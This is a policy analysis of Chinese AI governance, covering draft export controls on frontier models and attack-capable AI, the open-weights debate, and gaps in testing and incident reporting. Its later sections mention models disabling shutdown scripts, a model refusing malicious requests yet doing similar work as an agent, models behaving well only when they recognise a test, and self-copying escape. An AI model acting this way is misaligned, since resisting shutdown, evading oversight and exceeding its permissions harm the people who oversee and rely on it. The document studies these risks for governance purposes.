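Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence on size alone. It would probably also meet the ranking test for a licence. Independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy.

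DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is below both numerical thresholds, so its status depends on the ranking test. It ranked sixth worldwide on LiveBench, a benchmark of reasoning and task handling, according to HK01's *美國AI企業對中國同行優勢大幅收窄* (2026). It was also the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, according to Colville. Officials may take the OpenRouter ranking seriously, since Chinese state media cite it to show that Chinese models are popular abroad.

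Other rankings would cover more models. In June, SuperCLUE compared 21 models on Chinese-language tasks, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came close to fifth place, HK01 reported. The top ten in that ranking would include nearly half the models tested. Officials would also have to decide whether several versions of one company's model count as one place or several.

A ranking is a poor measure of danger. A model in tenth place could drop to eleventh when an American company releases a new one, even though its own abilities have not changed. An unreleased model has no public ranking. Safety is also one of the measures, so a company might need a licence for a model because it is among the world's ten safest.

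### What the ministries would ban

The ban most relevant to catastrophic risk covers AI that generates and alters malicious code. According to Colville, it applies to systems with high success rates at writing and running such code, evading cyber defences, escaping from sandboxes and copying themselves. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, adds that the ban covers only technology capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

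This wording fits a tool built for attacks better than a general model that can also hack well. Jincheng Tongda thinks it may matter whether a company designed a system specifically or mainly for such sensitive targets. Moonshot did not build Kimi K3 for hacking or escape, although the model showed some ability at both in government tests. Whether the ban would cover a more capable successor depends on the technical thresholds and on how officials treat general-purpose models.

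AI that helps find software flaws would need only a licence. This distinction has some basis, because a bank's security team needs to find flaws to repair them, but an attacker can use the same tool.

The draft's other bans would stop companies from exporting AI agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and certain highly accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses China's borders. Companies also could not export models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could do particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or public order.

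A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence even if the data stayed in China. The draft exempts data that are legally public, and models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. To use the second exemption, a company must also take security measures, make sure the model does not reproduce the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned. The Straits Times presents important data and large size as joint conditions, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda list them separately, so Kimi K3 would need a licence because of its size, whatever its training data.

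None of the AI entries in Akin's list covers help with biological weapons. The biomedical part of the announcement would ban exports of techniques for genetically altering pathogens to give them new abilities. But a model would not be banned from export just because it could explain those techniques.

### Who grants a licence, and what counts as an export

Under the two ministries' 2009 measures on restricted technology exports, a company applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the trade side while the provincial science department reviews the technology. MOFCOM did not say in its Q&A on Announcement 48 whether provinces would also decide on frontier models. If they did, a province that wanted its own company's deal to succeed could have a conflict of interest.

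The need for a licence would depend on how foreigners get access to a restricted model:

| How the model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Not an export of the model's technology |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
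| As published open weights | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |

A hacker abroad could therefore get help from a restricted model through an API without this counting as an export. The exemption has a reasonable safety argument behind it, since the company keeps control over its service that it would lose by handing over the weights. But the exemption applies even if the company does not monitor its users.

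MOFCOM promised that companies using an automatic licence could export almost as soon as they reported. Colville notes that no established procedure exists for technology exports. China has issued automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and companies usually wait ten working days for them. Colville expects MOFCOM to let most open-weight releases through and to use the system mainly to monitor them, but MOFCOM could later use it to delay or stop releases. In 2025 the ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary licences slowly.

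Suppose Z.ai trained a model that was very good at finding software flaws. It would probably need an ordinary licence to supply the model to one security company in Germany, but it could use an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone. Publishing would be riskier, because Z.ai could at least set conditions for a single customer, yet it would face the lighter procedure.

Automatic licences would not help with banned technologies. But technology already in the public domain is exempt from the AI controls, and Akin reads this exemption as covering the bans too. ChinaTalk therefore sees a reason for companies to rush releases before the list takes effect.

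### What companies must register now

The registration duty applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses a foreign party to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases. The rule on foreign ownership would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus.

The company itself decides whether its technology is on the list. It reports the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk adds that the form covers exports without a contract, which may refer to open-weight releases. ChinaTalk also found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration along with a draft, and thinks the government wants better information before settling the final list.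 Neither source mentions safety test results among the items reported.

Registration has not stopped releases so far. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The information came from one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts, and the broadcaster had reason to reassure the industry. Still, six days gives officials little time to examine a model closely.

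Companies may also struggle to tell what they must register. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster and more cheaply. Colville argues that DeepInfer, though not a model, could count as core technology because it supports V4.1 Flash. That would depend on whether officials accept OpenRouter's ranking.

### The Chinese debate on open weights

In a speech at the World AI Conference the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and warned about AI's rapid advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Officials have supported open source since at least 2021, when the government made it a priority in the 14th Five-Year Plan.

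The most practical argument for open weights is that they encourage adoption abroad. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that people who build on Qwen may buy more services from Chinese cloud companies. Open releases also attract investors and researchers. They especially help companies short of chips, because users run downloaded models on their own hardware, which leaves the developer more computing power for training.

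Open weights also make inspection easier, as the American tests of GLM-5.2 showed. A customer can look for backdoors in a downloaded model before connecting it to company files.

The defensive argument for open models is that a Chinese power company could use one to find flaws in its own network without sending sensitive code to anyone else, and no foreign supplier could cut off its access. These advantages matter more if, as the state security minister fears, American models threaten China's infrastructure. But attackers can download the same model, and they may find a flaw in old hospital software long before every hospital has repaired it.

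The objections are that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy, both of which TC260 acknowledged in its framework. Inspection therefore reduces the danger only if it happens before the weights are public, and staged releases allow time for this.

Moonshot technicians told an ASPI analyst that their research team preferred open source because of what it let them build, while the marketing team preferred closed models for their higher revenue (ASPI's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*). A company could therefore stop publishing its best weights for financial reasons rather than for safety, whatever MOFCOM decides.

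Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may adopt different rules for different levels of risk. Announcement 48 already contains a rough version of this. Companies could not release banned technology, would need an automatic licence to publish restricted technology, and could publish everything else freely. But if officials grant automatic licences without examining the model, only the bans would stop companies from publishing dangerous weights, and the bans do not cover biological risk.

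### Safety, technology and bargaining power

According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, MOFCOM warned that terrorists or other malicious groups could target critical infrastructure with AI that writes its own attack code. It said that export controls would help keep AI under human control. The ban on such systems fits this argument well, and it would be the first binding Chinese rule to treat self-replication and sandbox escape as reasons to restrict an AI system.

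The tests for frontier models fit a safety purpose less well. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can attack a power station is still dangerous when it is outdated. The top-ten test has the same problem because it measures a model against its competitors.

Chinese commentators often defend the list on economic grounds. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the list would help prevent the outflow of core technologies. A Global Times commentary complained that a leading Chinese AI video company had moved its whole team and technology to the United States under pressure from American investment rules. An HK01 commentator wrote in *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) that China now had leverage of its own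 against American chip controls.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) also points to a bargaining motive. It argues that regulators are looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Its examples for this claim are tunnelling machines, solar equipment and biotechnology, so it supports a bargaining motive for the wider package more than for the AI entries. MOFCOM denies that the list targets any country and calls the revision routine. But it has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give China something to offer its partners.

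The automatic licence for open weights makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese models spreading, while MOFCOM watches and can still intervene, than as a safeguard against misuse or the loss of technology. A government mainly worried about misuse would examine a powerful model before anyone published it, and one mainly worried about losing technology would hardly let companies give it away. Protecting technology and gaining leverage explain more of the list than safety does, although the ban on attack systems does seem to be a safety measure.

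Even that ban would cover only exports. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trained a model that could break into other computers and copy itself to them. The laboratory could not sell the model to a customer in Singapore, but Announcement 48 would not stop it from training the model further, using it in its own research or installing it at a Chinese power company. If the model escaped, it could copy itself to computers in Singapore without going through export licensing.

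Export controls could still produce useful safety information. Companies run tests to find out whether the ban applies to them, and other regulators could use the results. MOFCOM could make this information more useful if the final rules granted an automatic licence for open weights only after independent testers had examined the model.

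## The cases compared: can this division of duties prevent a catastrophe?

State bodies set most of the duties in the ten cases. Companies carry them out and usually make the first check on their own work.

| Case | Who sets the duty | Who carries it out | Who checks | Main risks | Trigger | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry, 2022 | CAC with other ministries | Platforms and their technical suppliers | CAC, mostly on paper | Sway over public opinion, unfair platform practices | Public influence | Takedown |
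| Chatbot approval, 2023 | Seven bodies, led by the CAC | Provider | Provincial, then central CAC | Forbidden content, discrimination | Public influence | Refusal, suspension, fines under other laws |
| Labels and companions, 2025–26 | CAC with other agencies | AI services, platforms, app stores | CAC, app stores | Deception, dependence, self-harm | AI-generated content; continuous emotional interaction | Warnings, suspension, small fines |
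| AI law, not passed | Legislature, on the State Council's proposal | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Undecided | None yet | None; courts can award damages after harm |
| Ethics review, 2026 | MIIT and nine other departments | Company's ethics committee | Outside experts, for listed projects | Dignity, health, public order, controllability | Research with ethical risks | Those in existing laws |
| Safety framework, 2024–26 | TC260 | Developers, providers, users | Nobody | Nearly all, including weapons and loss of control | Risk grade | None |
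| Agents, 2026 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Developers, platforms, users | Companies; officials in sensitive sectors | Leaks, unauthorised actions | Type of use | Recalls in sensitive sectors |
| Company commitments, 2024 | Industry alliance close to MIIT | 17 signatories | CAICT, by questionnaire | Frontier safety in general | Signature | None |
| Safety tests | No binding duty | CAICT, Concordia AI, foreign institutes | The same testers | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control | Company's consent or access to the model | None automatic |
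| Export draft, October 2026 | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Exporters | Commerce and science officials | Loss of technology, attack code, self-copying | Export of listed technology | Ban or refused licence |

The strongest sanctions apply where an AI service can influence the public. TC260's framework describes loss of control and AI help with weapons in the most detail, but nobody can punish a company for ignoring it. *AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng, arranges Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. In that scheme, binding regulations cover forbidden content, while catastrophic risk is left mostly to voluntary standards.

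The export draft is the clearest exception, since it would sort models by capability and ban exports of some AI that can escape a test environment or copy itself. The ethics measures cover research with no public users, although the company's own committee makes the final decision. The rules on AI companions also apply without the public-opinion trigger.

### The case for building on the existing system

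In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for adapting the system. The researchers, who work at universities in China, Britain and the United States, accept that current rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, but they want regulators to add compulsory tests for catastrophic risks. They would also require every frontier developer to maintain a frontier safety policy, which links precautions to specified levels of dangerous capability.

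For example, a developer might promise to test regularly whether its model helps untrained people grow a pathogen. If the help exceeded a set level, the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft, restrict access and tell the regulator. Officials and engineers can agree on such a plan even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these safety policies fit China's emergency law. The Emergency Response Law covers four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. Safety policies would belong to the first two. TC260 used the same four phases in its 2025 guidelines on AI incidents. In February 2025 the government also listed AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues define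 a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they conclude that officials are seriously considering such events. This reading is slightly generous, because the list does not specify what kind of AI incident the government had in mind.

They want the policies to be binding because companies can drop voluntary ones, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

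Sheehan made a related argument in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describing tools such as the algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding" that officials can reuse to make each new rule easier to build. TC260 has since worked quickly. Four months after version 1.0 of its safety framework, it published a draft plan of the standards the framework needed, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading, according to Sheehan and Singer.

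China's compulsory testing before release lets officials hold back a public chatbot. The tests would need different questions and a different trigger for officials to hold back a dangerous model. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, discussed the tests in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* and has written an article for *Time* headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

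A report for the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, went further and proposed international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks. According to AI Safety in China, these would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models.

### The case that it cannot work as built

Critics think the obstacle is the system's purpose as well as its gaps. At July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Graylin found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Developers followed the government's rules and already considered them a burden.

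This evidence comes from private conversations, so others can't check it. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought the official idea of safety was beginning to widen. But Graylin's account fits the rules as written. The CAC could add questions about pathogens to the chatbot standard and still never see a model that a company kept for its own engineers.

The existing rules may even reduce testing for frontier risks. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories do far less of this testing than American ones, partly because they spend so much effort on compliance. American companies historically faced few rules and put more work into voluntary tests. If he is right, Chinese companies might respond to a binding test for dangerous abilities, but they would need less other paperwork or more staff to do it well.

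Critics inside China focus on officials' capacity. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, argues with two colleagues that bureaucratic regulators inherently struggle to keep up with fast technological change. They propose "agile governance", which matches different regulatory tools to different risks. Zhang Linghan acknowledges that China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models. Neither rejects the system, and a scholar in China would have little room to argue in print that political security should come second.

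Angela Zhang, who teaches in the United States, points to a conflict of interest. As Zhang and colleagues summarise her work, the Chinese government makes AI policy and regulates companies, but it also invests in them, supplies them and buys from them. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. If the government ordered DeepSeek to delay its next model, it could therefore reduce the value of the state's own investment.

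### Do content-control skills transfer?

Some of the CAC's methods would work against weapons misuse with little change. Companies already sample and filter training data, keep banks of questions that a model must refuse, and monitor what users type. They could use the same software that finds banned political material to search for papers on nerve agents. In 2025 TC260 advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, according to Sheehan and Singer.

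Judging the answers is harder. An ordinary reviewer can recognise a forbidden slogan, but it takes a biologist to tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. Testers also need to know how much a model adds to what a person could do with a search engine and a textbook. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only other tools. A refusal rate does not measure it. A refusal rate also misses the risk from a model like GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but carried out similar work as an agent.

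Content control also depends on a company that officials can summon, so it does not reach copies of open-weight models that people run abroad.

Question banks are much less useful for testing loss-of-control risks, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Triolo explains that evaluators of frontier models need access to the training infrastructure, saved versions of the model and data on its internal activity. The CAC can demand explanations and technical support from providers of AI services to the public, but its chatbot procedure doesn't involve this kind of access.

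Other state powers could help more. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies that rent out computing power monitor their machines for signs that a runaway AI is copying itself and cut off the hardware it needs. MIIT regulates telecoms networks, and the police can inspect a provider's systems, so both could support such a response inside China.

Sheehan thought in 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, the CAC's main expertise. This has partly happened. MIIT leads the ethics reviews and MOFCOM leads the export controls, but TC260, which works under the CAC, still writes the most detailed guidance on frontier dangers.

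### Who checks a model before a company uses it internally?

No Chinese AI rule requires an independent capability test before a company uses a new model internally. The ethics measures come closest, but the experts involved review the ethics committee's opinion rather than test the model, and many projects never go to those experts.

The 2024 commitments have a similar gap. Signatories promised to assess safety "before models and services are made public", so the deadline is the date of publication. They also promised to test models throughout their life, but they choose the tests themselves. In July 2025 companies updated the commitments at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, and five more companies signed. The new text is still voluntary. According to Zhang and colleagues, it adds a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

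A model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A Chinese developer may detect dangerous abilities without telling anyone. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but did not publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the tests were or what DeepSeek would have done after a bad result.

Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the Chinese institution best able to check such work. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The lab also trains its own models, so other developers might hesitate to show it theirs.

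Zhang and colleagues want companies, regulators and independent evaluators to test models regularly, and they list suspending internal access as one possible response to a dangerous model. Their proposal would address the gap if evaluators had a legal right to see models during training, but not if the duty began only when a company applied to launch a chatbot.

### Would the state accept the economic cost?

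The campaign against internet platforms from 2020 to 2022 is good evidence that Beijing will hurt its leading companies when it considers the reason important enough. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that officials had initially left the internet giants alone as long as they censored content. Officials then began to see wider financial, social and political risks. After a speech by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, they blocked the stock market listing of the company behind the payment app Alipay, then tightened control of the whole sector to limit those risks. The DiDi case and Alibaba's fine date from the same period.

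Gewirtz expects something similar for AI, which he thinks has so far faced mainly censorship and a few other rules. Sheehan calls the government's usual sequence "control, harness, govern", meaning that officials first control a technology's effect on speech, then use it to improve the economy, and later deal with its wider social effects. For AI, he dates the first phase to 2021–2023, places the AI Plus programme in the second, and sees the rules on AI companions as the start of the third.

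This sequence offers limited reassurance about catastrophic risk. Officials cracked down on internet companies after the companies had become very large and the problems were visible. Regulators can still fine a monopoly at that stage, but a fine would not contain an epidemic that had already started.

The state's willingness to accept economic costs also changes. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) finds that AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders saw China's technology and economy, and that they put innovation before early regulation when they believed China was catching up. Chinese models are now close to the best American ones, which might make leaders more willing to regulate, but officials also hope AI will help with deflation and an ageing population.

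China has already slowed its AI companies for some purposes. In 2023 companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026). Gewirtz says regulators have stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted because the regulators feared giving the United States leverage. In early 2026 central regulators restricted OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security. In these cases officials gave up some speed to protect information control, independence from the United States or government data, all of which they already valued highly.

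It is less certain that they would do so to prevent a biological attack. Sheehan suggested that Chinese leaders worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists, which might explain their scepticism about AI-made weapons. He called this idea "half-baked", and Gewirtz disagreed with it. Gewirtz thinks Xi's leadership plans for the worst case more than any other government he knows, and is unconcerned because of its assumptions about what AI can do. If Gewirtz is right, convincing test results could change the leadership's mind. On Sheehan's account, they might matter less unless they showed a threat from a hostile state.

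### The official answer to calls for a slowdown

Slowing the development of frontier models would be much more burdensome than another test, and Beijing has not proposed it. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and believe technical standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks. Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV's *Explained*. MIRI records that China's former UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had earlier told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

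State media reacted angrily in September 2026 when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for frontier development to slow. On 13 September *Global Times* described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The next day *China Daily* called the three companies' position a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and objected to a global safety framework that excluded China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global governance.

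The complaint about exclusion has some merit, because a slowdown that American companies designed among themselves could protect their lead. But the editorials discussed the companies' motives and gave no evidence that engineers can control the most capable systems. *Global Times* itself warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide.

The official position also depends on what leaders mean by control. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech explains that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Although the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, the contributor found it unclear whether the leadership worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

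A stop button works only if the AI system cannot disable it. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A year later, TC260 acknowledged reports that models had disabled shutdown scripts. No binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to prove that their emergency controls work on a model that resists them.

### Would bad news reach the leadership?

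General warnings about AI can reach China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also discussed safety privately with Chinese officials that summer. Zheng's warning makes it more likely that the leaders have heard this argument, though it doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

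News of a particular failure reaches the state less easily. Angela Zhang writes in DigiChina's forum that the state often delays sweeping intervention until problems become "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". The platform crackdown fits this description, since Ma's speech and DiDi's share sale were public events and the complaints about delivery algorithms reached regulators after a magazine published them. If a model hid its abilities in a company laboratory, no customers or couriers would be affected, so journalists would have no complaints from them to report.

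Local officials and engineers may also have reasons to keep quiet about problems. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Being judged on stability encourages them to prevent accidents, but also to hide any that happen. When ByteDance apps failed to label AI content, local CAC offices penalised the staff responsible. An engineer who expected a similar penalty might repair a fault without reporting it.

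Even a prompt report could go to an official who did not understand it. Asia Society calls this split between knowledge and power the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in the United States too. Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of how Chinese officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos. Some dismissed it as another cybersecurity problem, while others seemed alarmed.

Other governments have tried to make early reporting easier. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a model that resists shutdown on its developer's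 own servers might not count as one. The NDRC's promised disclosure rules could cover such a case if they applied to unreleased models and protected the engineers who reported it.
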